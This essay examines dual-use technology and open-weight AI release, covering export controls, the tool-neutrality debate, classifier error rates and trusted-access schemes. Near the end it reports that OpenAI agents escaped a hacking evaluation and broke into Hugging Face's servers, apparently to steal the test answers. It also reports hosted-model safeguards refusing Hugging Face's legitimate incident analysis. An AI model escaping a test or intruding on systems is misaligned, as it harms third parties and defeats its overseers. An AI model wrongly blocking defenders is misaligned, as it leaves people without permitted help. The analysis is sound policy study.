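# Dual-use AI and open-weight release: liberty, security and responsibility for misuse

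## What are dual-use technology and open-weight AI?

Some software mistakes let an outsider read, change or shut down things that should be out of reach. Security specialists call these mistakes vulnerabilities. Defenders and attackers search for them in much the same way, by reading the code, guessing where it might fail and testing the guess. A defender then writes a correction (a patch), while an attacker writes a program that takes advantage of the flaw (an exploit). Many organisations pay for penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission so that the owner can fix what they find. If an attacker finds a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, the flaw is called a "zero-day", because the maker has had zero days to prepare a patch.

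An AI model that is good at finding vulnerabilities is useful to both attackers and defenders, so a rule that withholds it from everyone to stop attackers also withholds it from defenders. Technology that can help both sides is dual-use, and it existed long before AI. Dual-use is a particular problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machine, because developers cannot control who uses them or take them back after release.

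### Two meanings of "dual use"

In arms control and trade law, a dual-use item is one with both civilian and military uses. For example, a machine that mills ship propellers can make them for freighters or submarines. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied eight such machines to the Soviet Union, and the United States said the machines made Soviet submarines much harder to detect.

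The sale broke the rules of CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies had set up in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom kept one list for nuclear equipment, one for munitions and an industrial list for dual-use goods such as supercomputers and semiconductors. It rested on an informal agreement, had 14 staff in the 1980s and could not punish violators. It disbanded in 1994, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. The arrangement's 42 member states agree on common lists and exchange information, but it is not legally binding and no member can veto another's exports.

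The Wassenaar dual-use list has ten categories, among them electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security, and it covers software and technical know-how as well as hardware. Before adding an item, governments must consider whether buyers could get it outside the member states, whether its export can be controlled effectively, and whether it can be specified clearly. These criteria have been hard to apply to software. The members wanted to stop Western firms from selling surveillance tools to abusive governments, so in December 2013 they added "intrusion software", meaning programs that defeat a computer's protections to extract data. Technology companies objected that the wording was broad enough to hinder penetration testing and sharing information about threats.

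The European Union's 2021 regulation follows the same idea. Its official summary, EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, defines dual-use items as those with civil and military purposes and expressly includes software. Canada's list, published by Global Affairs Canada, leaves out basic scientific research and technology "in the public domain". That exemption hints at a limit of export control, which presupposes a seller, a buyer and a border between them, and so has little effect on what is already freely available worldwide.

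Biologists and their critics gave the term its other meaning, which contrasts beneficial uses with harmful ones. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (National Research Council, 2004), an influential American report, described biotechnology as a field whose methods improve human life and could also be used for bioterrorism. Two episodes shaped the debate. *Governance of dual-use research* (Selgelid, 2009) recounts how, in 2001, Australian researchers trying to control pests by making mice sterile published their accidental discovery of a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The finding suggested a way to make smallpox resist vaccines. Ten years later, two studies showed how to alter H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in influenza research. According to *Dual-use decision making* (Evans, 2015), a US advisory board first recommended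 withholding key details of the method, then reversed itself in 2012 after the researchers revised their papers.

The two meanings classify uses differently. Vaccinating soldiers is a military use of biology but a beneficial one, and drafting scam messages with a chatbot is a civilian use of AI but a harmful one. Arguments about AI are mostly about benefit and harm, although export law still uses the civilian and military sense. The target of government control also changed. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of synthetic biology, describes a shift of concern from technologies and materials, which a customs officer can at least in principle stop, to research itself. The National Research Council thought it futile to imagine that anyone could physically restrict biotechnology as governments restrict fissile material, because the knowledge and equipment had already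 spread around the world.

### The dual-use dilemma

Miller and Selgelid (2008), in *Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences*, explain that the dilemma arises because the same research can sometimes be used for both good and harm. Whoever controls the research can restrict it and lose some of the good, or share it and make the harm easier. Good intentions don't resolve the dilemma, as the mousepox team found, because the harm depends on what other people later do.

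*The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* applies the term "dual-use" both to projects that create scientific knowledge and to projects that spread existing knowledge. For AI, the corresponding steps are training a model and publishing it, and a developer can do one without the other.

Almost anything has some harmful use, so knowing that a technology is dual-use is little help in judging it. The conventional approach, as Evans describes it, is to weigh how likely each use is and how much good or harm it would do, taking into account that users differ in what they can carry out. Evans also cites more practical tests: how accessible the technology is, how easy it is to misuse, how large the harm could be and how soon it might come.

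Selgelid holds that neither scientific progress nor security deserves absolute priority, and doubts that either scientists or officials can be trusted to balance the two alone. The mousepox researchers would have needed to know who might get hold of smallpox virus to judge their paper, and that information, if it existed, was classified. Their careers also depended on publishing. Officials may have that information, but they are likely to favour security and may not recognise a paper's scientific value.

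### Weights and who holds them

An AI model of the kind discussed here consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The finished weights determine how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished model is stored as a set of files, which cost almost nothing to copy.

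Most people use hosted models, such as Anthropic's Claude. The weights stay on computers that the provider controls, and the user sends a request through an app or another program and receives only the answer. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Examples include Meta's Llama 4, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, whose main models are hosted. Running a model on hardware that the user controls is called local deployment. This hardware can be a rented server, as long as the developer cannot monitor it. The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

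People often call all of these models "open source", usually wrongly. An open-source model comes with the freedom to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, and with the materials needed to exercise that freedom, such as training data, code and documentation. Specialists still disagree about which materials a developer must provide and whether a licence may forbid particular uses. Bengio and colleagues explain that Llama falls short on most definitions because Meta publishes the code for running the model but not for training it, and attaches restrictive conditions. BLOOM, from the BigScience research project, comes with its data and code, but its licence also restricts use. The distinction has limited relevance to misuse, because a licence will not stop someone who means to break the law, and such a person needs the weights far more than the training data.

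Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It costs a small fraction of what the original training did, and it is the main reason a downloaded model is more than a free copy of a hosted one. Developers have fine-tuned open-weight models for languages with few speakers, for legal drafting and for medical notes. The same procedure can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the fine-tuning runs on the provider's machines and the weights stay there.

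### What a provider can no longer do

A company that hosts a model stands between the model and everyone who uses it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe the powers that this position gives a company and what becomes of them after open release:

| Power | Hosted model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| See use | The provider can log requests, look for misuse and check who its customers are | The developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines |
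| Refuse | The model has learned to decline some requests, and separate filters screen requests and answers | Users can switch the filters off and fine-tune the refusals away |
| Ban | The provider can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Patch | One correction reaches every user | The developer can publish a better version, but old copies stay as they were |
| Withdraw | The provider can take the model out of service | The developer can stop offering the files, but existing copies still work |

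In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because people had downloaded their own copies. When Casper and colleagues wrote, that model was being downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models.

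Monitoring helps a developer identify which accounts to ban. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It had banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News pointed out in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic could discover this partly because it runs the system Claude operates on. If the same people had run a downloaded model on their own hardware, its developer would have had no records to examine.

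Hosted models' safeguards fail too, since determined users keep finding prompts that get around them. Some control also remains after open release. A site such as Hugging Face can take down a model that someone has altered for harmful ends. This deters casual users, though Bengio and colleagues note that motivated ones can still find copies elsewhere. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights also remain until someone removes them, and many users have neither the skill nor the wish to do so.

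Some local deployments are supervised. A hospital or bank that installs an open-weight model for its staff can filter requests, restrict access and keep logs, just as a provider would. Microsoft and NVIDIA advised companies on such measures in a joint paper in October 2026. Help Net Security reported in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that the paper's point was that whoever runs the model becomes responsible for safeguards a provider would otherwise supply. An organisation may handle these safeguards well, but someone who downloads a model to commit a crime will not apply them at all.

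A developer that hosts a model can publish the weights later, after watching how people use the model, but once it has published them it cannot go back to hosting alone. Thieves or insiders might also take this choice away by copying a hosted model's weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft up to December 2025.

### Liberty and security

Liberty, in this debate, is the freedom to use, study and modify a tool without anyone's permission, which is close to the freedom that open-source licences grant. When a provider loses one of the powers in the table, nobody can exercise that power over the user any longer. A person with a private copy needs no account, cannot lose access because a company changes its policy, and can keep sensitive data on their own hardware. *The Singapore Consensus* lists decentralising power and supporting safety research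 among the benefits of open weights, alongside the dangers of unsupervised use and irreversible spread.

Evans also defines security broadly, as the protection of something valuable, such as health, against loss. For AI, this means protection from harm by other people and institutions. Criminals and terrorists are the usual examples, but governments that spy on their citizens and companies that mishandle their customers' data also threaten people's security. A person may therefore want protection both from an attacker who has a powerful model and from a state or company that has the only one.

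*The dual use of research ethics committees* observes that some writers on research ethics use "dual-use dilemma" to name the tension between freedom and security itself. The term suits a case in which a scientist wants to publish and the public wants protection, but it suits software less well. When AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyze how the attack had worked. CBS News reported that the safeguards on leading hosted models, including Claude, misclassified this analysis as attempted hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face investigated the attack with open-weight models instead, relying on the freedom to run them without anyone's permission.

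## Is a tool morally neutral?

Opponents of restricting a technology often argue that it is only a tool, and that the authorities should go after the people who misuse it. This argument relies on what philosophers call the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that only the uses of a tool are good or bad, not the tool itself. The same knife can peel an orange for a starving person or kill an innocent one.

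Guns are the usual test case. *On Guns and other Devices*, an essay by the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, describes how the National Rifle Association, the main American gun lobby, uses the slogan that people, not guns, kill people to argue against any gun control. A defender of open-weight release could similarly argue that model weights are only numbers, so the law should deal with criminals rather than restrict the weights. This argument works only if tools are morally neutral and their neutrality is a reason not to restrict them.

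### Pitt's argument

The American philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the thesis its fullest defence in 2014. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), who rejects the thesis, sets out Pitt's argument like this:

1. If tools contain values in any interesting sense, people must be able to find those values by examining the tools.
2. People cannot find values by examining tools.
3. So tools either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

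The second premise draws on Pitt's account of a value as someone's endorsement of a state of affairs they prefer, which moves them to act. A hammer has no aims and endorses nothing, so values belong to the people who make and use it. Pitt invites critics to point to the value on a bridge's blueprint. They can point to the figure for the height, but it is one of many figures on the drawing, and nothing marks any of them as moral. The "trivial sense" allows for engineers weighing cost against safety when they choose a design. Pitt accepts that they do, but argues that this isn't special to technology, because people weigh such things in every decision they make.

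Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, restates the thesis as a claim about consequences, which makes it easier to test. On this version, an invention can do more harm than good only if people want things they deserve condemnation for wanting, or don't know what they are doing. The argument is that an invention changes the world only through people's use of it or their reactions to its possible use. If users go ahead knowing that the result will be bad, the fault lies in what they want. Otherwise it lies in their ignorance, as with the anti-nausea drug thalidomide, whose makers and users did not foresee its disastrous side effects. Even the Nazi gas chambers could count as neutral on this view, because nobody would have built them without wanting to murder people.

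### Values in the design

Winner, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), argued that physical things can settle political questions. His famous example is a set of bridges over Long Island's parkways. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses had them built low so that buses could not pass, which kept Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport away from the beaches. Historians have challenged the evidence for this story. Another of Winner's examples, a mechanical tomato harvester, does not depend on anyone intending harm. The machine paid off only for large growers, who could then sell more cheaply. Tomato prices fell, and small growers had to pick more by hand to earn the same money.

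Pitt answers the bridge example by attributing the racism to Moses, not to the height of his bridges. If manufacturers had sold lower buses in response, the same bridges would have let everyone through. Winner partly agrees, and calls the view that only the surrounding social system matters a useful corrective to naive talk about the "impact" of machines.

Miller replies that values built into objects last longer than opinions. Attitudes to race in America changed a great deal after Moses, but the bridges stayed as they were. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled passengers, but doing so now would mean digging much of it up. Pitt could accept this and still say that what lasts is an effect of somebody's values. The durability matters either way, particularly for open weights, which a developer cannot take back.

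Miller also proposes a test: an object embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a morally loaded function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. It then embodies the value associated with that function. The furnaces of the Nazi death camps pass this test, because they had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and mixed the ashes of different people, which no ordinary crematorium would do. The test is less decisive for the high bars that divide a city bench into seats. They are meant to stop homeless people from sleeping there, but they can also help an elderly person stand up.

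Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, thinks that several of Miller's objections miss Pitt's argument, but rejects its second premise on other grounds. Pitt looks for values among properties such as weight and colour, which leave out what an object is for. Without knowing that, nobody could say that a hammer is a bad hammer or that a car has broken down. Historians can discover an object's function by reading designers' papers, and sociologists by studying how people use it. If the intended function is wrongful and most actual use matches it, Heyndels considers it fair to say that the object carries a bad value. Both conditions are needed because people may use an object in ways its designer did not intend. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not mean dynamite for killing people. Heyndels adds that because Pitt claims tools *cannot* carry values, one counterexample is enough to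 refute the claim, and a critic can still agree that hammers are neutral.

Pitt's best answer is that all this research is about people. A detective may infer malice from a wound without thinking that the malice is in the wound. This seems defensible, but it concedes that a tool's design can be good evidence of what someone intended and of what others will probably do. That makes the thesis much less useful to anyone who wants to build without asking questions.

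### What a tool makes easy

Another philosopher, Michael Klenk, doubts that we should judge an object by its designers' intentions. Outsiders often cannot discover those intentions, and two manufacturers could make physically identical products for different purposes. Klenk looks instead at an object's affordances, the actions it makes possible for someone who wants to perform them. An assault rifle makes killing easy, while killing someone with a spoon would take extreme effort. To grade such cases, Klenk asks how many people would gain the ability, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how ordinary the required circumstances are.

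Pitt can say that the bad thing here is the killing, which people do. But the rifle and the spoon still differ as objects, since the same person with the same wish would get very different results with each.

Morrow explains how such differences change behaviour. In Morrow's model, inventions reduce the time, effort, discomfort or money needed to reach a goal. A theatre lover who lives three hours from Broadway might settle for the local amateur company, then switch to Broadway when a fast train cuts the journey to one hour. The train changes what she does without changing her preferences.

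The same mechanism can lead decent people to a bad result. A fishing community using traditional methods would struggle to empty a large fishery. Industrial equipment makes it easy, and once enough boats are overfishing, a captain who holds back loses income without saving the fish. Everyone ends up worse off, which nobody wanted, though everyone may have foreseen it. Defenders of neutrality can object that the captains are selfish, and that selfishness is a vice. Morrow replies that morality does not require people to make large sacrifices that achieve nothing. The neutrality thesis would also be of little practical use if it held only for perfectly virtuous people.

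Misuse of AI usually involves worse motives than a fishing captain's, and Morrow sketches an extension of the model for people who are tempted but have some conscience. Suppose a fraud would bring someone a gain worth 10, take time and effort worth 8, and cause guilt worth 4. The total is 10 − 8 − 4 = −2, so the person stays honest. If a new tool cuts the time and effort to 3, the total becomes 10 − 3 − 4 = 3, and the same person with the same conscience commits the fraud. Pitt could fairly say that this person was always willing to cheat if it took little enough effort. That may settle whom to blame, but the tool is still the reason there is one more fraud.

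### From kitchen knives to attack programs

The two views come apart most clearly over a range of tools. The entries below are rough judgements, and people disagree most about handguns.

| Tool | Share of uses that are harmful | Worst plausible harm | Skill it supplies | Reach | Can a designer remove the harmful use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife | Tiny | A few deaths | Almost none | Arm's length | Partly: a rounded tip still chops |
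| Lockpick | Small | Burglary | Little, since the user must learn to pick | One door at a time | No: owners and burglars open a lock in the same way |
| Handgun | Varies with the country and with what counts as harm | Dozens of deaths | Much: an untrained person can kill from a distance | One place | Hardly: whatever stops an attacker can kill a victim |
| Nerve agent | Nearly all, apart from tests of masks and antidotes | Thousands of deaths | Little, since making and spreading it takes expertise | Everyone in the contaminated area | No |
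| Encryption software | Small | Concealment of a serious plot | Much: strong secrecy without any mathematics | Anyone with a computer | Not without weakening it for others |
| Program built only to attack | Nearly all, apart from study by defenders | Hospitals and companies shut down in many countries | Much, if it is ready to run | Every vulnerable machine it can contact | No: nothing useful would be left |

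Strict neutrality implies that none of the six objects is morally at fault, which seems no help to anyone who has to decide which of them a shop may sell.

Looking for embodied values does distinguish these technologies, though not always helpfully. Encryption does well on Miller's test because its distinctive features serve confidentiality, which most people value, but it gives kidnappers the same confidentiality. Nerve agents raise the opposite problem for any test based on the maker's purpose, because the German chemists who discovered the first ones in the 1930s were looking for insecticides. Klenk's approach handles that case better because it is based on what the substance enables people to do.

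A defender of neutrality can also be more flexible and judge a tool by how people will probably use it. On this view, an engineer should refuse to build a death camp because its users will certainly murder people. Miller objects that this reason is too weak, since it obliges the engineer to weigh the murders against any good uses that someone can think up. The objection has force for death camps, but governments weigh harms against benefits for most dangerous things, including nerve agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans nerve agents as weapons but lets states keep small amounts for medical and protective research.

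The columns of the table are therefore more useful than the word "neutral", and people on both sides of the argument can use them. They also have to be read together. Ignoring differences between users, the harm to expect from misuse is roughly

number of users × share who attempt harm × chance of success × harm per success.

If one user in a million attempts harm with a tool, 100 million users will make 100 attempts. The more skill the tool supplies, the more likely those attempts are to succeed, and the tool may also tempt people who would not otherwise have tried. Greater reach increases the number of users, the harm each can do, or both. The worst plausible harm needs separate attention because a society can absorb many small losses more easily than one enormous loss, even if the total is the same.

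The options for controlling a tool depend on whether a designer can remove its harmful use. If a rounded tip prevents stabbings and the knife still chops, there is little reason to consider banning knives. A lockpick can't be redesigned this way, so the choice is whether to have lockpicks at all, or whether to sell them to everyone or only to locksmiths.

### In what sense is an AI model neutral?

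Unlike a bridge, a language model can answer questions about its values. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used a standard questionnaire from personality psychology to compare the values that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek express. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) explains that texts reflect the assumptions of the culture that produced them, and that a model trained on those texts picks up the assumptions whether or not its developer intends it. Pitt could reply that a model's answers show patterns in human writing and that the model need not endorse anything.

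Other values are deliberate. A developer decides which texts to include, which skills to train further and which requests the model should learn to refuse. At least some of these values can be removed without removing the model's skills, since people can fine-tune an open-weight model until it stops refusing, and it can still write and program afterwards. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) therefore makes too strong a claim for the present purpose when it argues that knowledge and values are inseparable in a language model because training favours answers that are both correct and acceptable to users.

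People who call a model neutral may mean several different things, and one can be true while another is false. If they mean that it is free of its makers' values, they are wrong, for the reasons just given. If they mean that it helps good and bad uses equally, they are making a prediction that needs testing. A model might be much better at finding flaws in software than at repairing them, and that gap could change with the next version.

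They may instead mean that the model has no aims of its own. Danaher, a legal philosopher, writes that technology would stop being neutral if it developed preferences and acted on them. The claim that a model has no aims is plausible for one that only answers questions, but less so for AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, like the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers. Morrow's version of the thesis could still explain such a break-in by the ignorance of the people running the agents. But if agents often do things that nobody asked for, the way they were built is a better explanation than their users' ignorance.

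A tool is neutral, in the most defensible sense of the word, when it works the same way for everyone. A downloaded model cannot check whether a person who wants to break into a server owns it. Once its refusals are removed, it gives the same help to someone who wants to repair the server as to someone who wants to steal from it. This kind of neutrality makes the model dual-use and offers little reassurance about misuse.

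Judged by the features in the table, a general-purpose model is several tools at once. It resembles the kitchen knife when it drafts letters and a lockpick when it finds vulnerabilities, except that it also supplies the skill that used to limit what burglars could do. How much skill it supplies depends on the model and the task, but its reach is plainly wide. It would make sense to judge each capability separately, but a developer publishes all of them in the same set of files. Anyone who downloads the model to draft letters therefore also gets its ability to find vulnerabilities, unless the developer has found a way to leave that out.

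### Why neutrality does not settle restriction

Arguments about whether AI is neutral are often about regulation. The philosopher Luciano Floridi complains in OEB Insights' *On Good and Evil* (2023) that people keep calling AI neutral and concluding that laws should cover its uses and leave its design alone. Floridi rejects the premise, but the conclusion would not follow even if the premise were true. Ammonium nitrate is a fertiliser that bombers have used as an explosive. European Union law bars the general public from buying it in concentrated form, but farmers can still get it for their work. One can support that rule and still think fertiliser is morally neutral. *All Technology is Value-neutral* defends the neutrality thesis while accepting that not all technology is beneficial.

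Rejecting neutrality does not imply that research should be restricted, either. Morrow rejects it and still sees a case for leaving most research and development alone. Nobody can reliably predict how people will use an invention decades later, in combination with inventions that do not exist yet. And if society punished inventors for uses they could not have foreseen, sensible engineers would stop inventing. These reasons are weaker when the harmful use is already well known, as fraud and hacking are, and weaker still when the proposal is to delay publication or limit access.

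The belief that tools are morally neutral may even make open release harder to defend. On this view the fault lies with the users, so the usual advice is to restrain the people who abuse a technology and leave its inventors alone. That advice assumes that somebody can identify the abusers in time. The provider of a hosted model has some chance of doing so, but once the weights are public the job falls mostly to the police, who tend to act after the harm is done. Someone who thinks that everything depends on the users therefore has good reason to ask, before the weights are released, who those users will be.

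## Can harmful uses be blocked while protective ones are kept?

A provider that wants to know who its users are has to start with what they type. In December 2025 the developers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, announced a critical flaw. A company's security team could run a working demonstration of the attack on its own server to check that the patch had worked, while a criminal could run it on the servers of companies that had not yet installed the patch. Either of them might ask an AI model for it in the same words.

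According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refuses to write the demonstration and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a server runs an affected version. This helps the security team somewhat, but they can't use it to check whether their patch stops the attack.

Asking users to explain themselves is of limited help, because an attacker can easily claim to own the server. Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of a live vaccine, which scientists make by growing the pathogen it protects against. Another example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that came out of work on the toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know about this ambiguity and make dangerous tasks look like ordinary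 research.

The purpose of some requests is clear. Hardly anyone has a protective reason to spread ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and an explanation of what a password is would help almost no one do harm. Purpose is harder to judge for the many requests in between, which in computer security include requests for help with finding flaws, testing exploits and taking malicious programs apart.

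### What a filter's errors add up to

Many filters on hosted models are classifiers, which are smaller AI systems. A classifier can be quite accurate and still be wrong about most of the requests it blocks. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider receives 1,000,000 requests and that 1 in 1,000 is malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
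|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,930 | 979,070 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 20,930 requests that the filter blocks, 950 are malicious, which is about 4.5%. The reason is that legitimate requests are 999 times as common, so even a small error rate among them produces a large number of errors. In general, the malicious share of what a filter blocks is

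(p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × w),

where p is the share of all requests that are malicious, c is the share of those that the filter catches, and w is the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks. For half of the blocked requests to be malicious, w would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

As misuse gets rarer, a larger share of the blocked requests are innocent. If only 1 request in 100,000 were malicious, about 1 in 2,100 blocked requests would be malicious. The most serious kinds of misuse are probably also the rarest, so a filter against them will mostly stop innocent people.

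That alone is no reason to switch the filter off. In the example, it wrongly blocks about 21 legitimate requests for every malicious one it stops, and whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A provider might accept that ratio to prevent help with a biological weapon but reject it for spam. The ratio becomes harder to defend as the provider tightens the filter. Suppose a stricter setting catches 99% of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 10% of legitimate ones. It stops 40 more malicious requests and 79,920 more legitimate ones, or roughly 2,000 legitimate requests for each additional malicious one.

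An average error rate also doesn't show whose requests are wrongly blocked. Suppose 20,000 of the legitimate requests come from security work, and these account for 15,000 of the 19,980 wrongful blocks. The filter then blocks three-quarters of legitimate security requests but only about 0.5% of other legitimate requests. A security analyst would find the model nearly useless, while someone who uses it to draft letters would hardly notice the filter.

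An attacker whose request is blocked can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance that at least one succeeded. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider that sees a run of blocked requests can close the account, which is one reason monitoring matters as well as filtering.

Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin is partly meant to contain jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards. A small jailbreak may then reach only the harmless requests in the margin. When Amazon researchers got round the safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained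 a classifier that blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Developers can improve filters so that they block fewer harmless requests. At launch, Anthropic's Fable 5 used a classifier that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. By August 2026, it diverted about 85% fewer biology requests in Anthropic's tests. The change mostly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Fable 5 still did not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists had to use weaker models.

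Wrongful blocks can also fall because the provider permits more. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version's cybersecurity safeguards wrongly block 60% fewer requests, partly because users may now ask it to find vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. To that extent, the drop comes from Anthropic's decision that finding flaws was safe enough to allow for both defenders and attackers, rather than from a classifier that is better at telling them apart.

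### Checking the person instead of the request

If the text of a request doesn't show its purpose, a provider can look at other evidence, such as who sent it. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) described OpenAI as shifting from restricting what its models do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities, an approach known as trusted access. OpenAI planned to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

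Once OpenAI has vetted a user, GPT-5.5 will write the demonstration of the React flaw. If the same user asks it to run the attack against a live website, it declines and suggests ways to check systems the user owns. A further version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, will carry out the live test, but OpenAI reserves it for specialists such as authorised penetration testers and checks their identity more strictly. OpenAI says it trained this version mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable. The levels therefore differ much more in what the model will do for a user than in what it can do.

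Anthropic runs a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which in October 2026 absorbed Project Glasswing, its earlier arrangement for organisations that protect critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that its general models block most cyber work, and sets out three levels of access for vetted users. Anthropic tested two of these levels, and ordinary access, on a benchmark of ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. The model was Claude Opus 5.5 every time, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported the results:

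| Access | Who can have it | Attempts blocked, out of 50 | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Anyone | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | Security teams protecting their own systems, and some individual researchers | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems with permission | 0 | 34 |

Defense Access is meant for investigating incidents and analysing malicious programs, and the benchmark consists of attacks, so the 46 blocks at that level are not a failure. For the same reason, the test doesn't measure how often the filters would interrupt defensive work. It does show that one model can range from useless to quite effective for hacking, depending on what its provider knows about the user. The third level, Specialized Access, is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank payments, and Anthropic reviews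 those applicants together with the US government.

Vetting works because p, the share of requests that are malicious, is lower among the people who pass. In the example, suppose the provider vets the people behind 16,000 of the 20,000 legitimate security requests and stops filtering their requests. If the blocks had been spread evenly across security work, 12,000 legitimate requests that were previously blocked now get through. The filter still catches the same 950 malicious requests from everyone else, and their share of what it blocks rises from 4.5% to nearly 11% without any improvement to the classifier.

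This assumes that no attacker passes the check. An attacker who passes it, or who takes over a vetted account, gets help that the public can't get. OpenAI therefore requires individual users of its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving away a password. Both companies also keep some blocks in place for vetted users. Under Red Team Access, Claude still won't deploy ransomware, and Help Net Security notes that Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to stay within the scope that a researcher sets, so that a vetted user's agent is less likely to enter somebody else's systems.

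Trusted access also leaves people out. Individual researchers cannot get Red Team Access, and a review for that level may take a few weeks, so anyone who has not applied before an emergency has to handle it with the ordinary model. Biologists waited longer than security teams. In August 2026, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that the Fable models would keep blocking professional biology while the company set up an access programme with the US government.

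### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that the agents had escaped from a test of their hacking skill and were apparently trying to steal the answers. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its staff then had to find out what the intruder had done, which passwords and keys it had reached, and which of its actions were decoys.

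The record of the attack ran to more than 17,000 events, too many to read quickly by hand, so the investigators used AI agents to analyze it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the hosted models they tried first blocked the work because it involved submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. A classifier has little way to tell whether someone submitting a log full of attack commands is studying the attack or carrying it out. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Anthropic had returned Fable 5 to service with its stricter classifier at the start of that month.

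The investigators instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They estimated that this work took hours instead of the usual days. The agents had encrypted much of the code they used, and according to the technical timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of it. Running the model locally also meant that neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials in it had to leave the company.

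Hugging Face makes money from open models, so it has an interest in how people understand this story. But OpenAI, whose main business is hosted models, confirms that the investigation with open models was under way when the two companies' teams first spoke. The episode is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can stop a legitimate defender during an emergency, which someone could have dismissed as a theoretical worry before July 2026. It is also good evidence that an open-weight model was good enough to take over the work.

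The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence against safeguards in general. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI and Anthropic already offered trusted access at the time, but OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes that programme as a way to use the models without the restrictive filters. If the investigators had joined such a programme earlier, they might have finished the work with a hosted model, but they would still have had to send the credentials in the log to another company.

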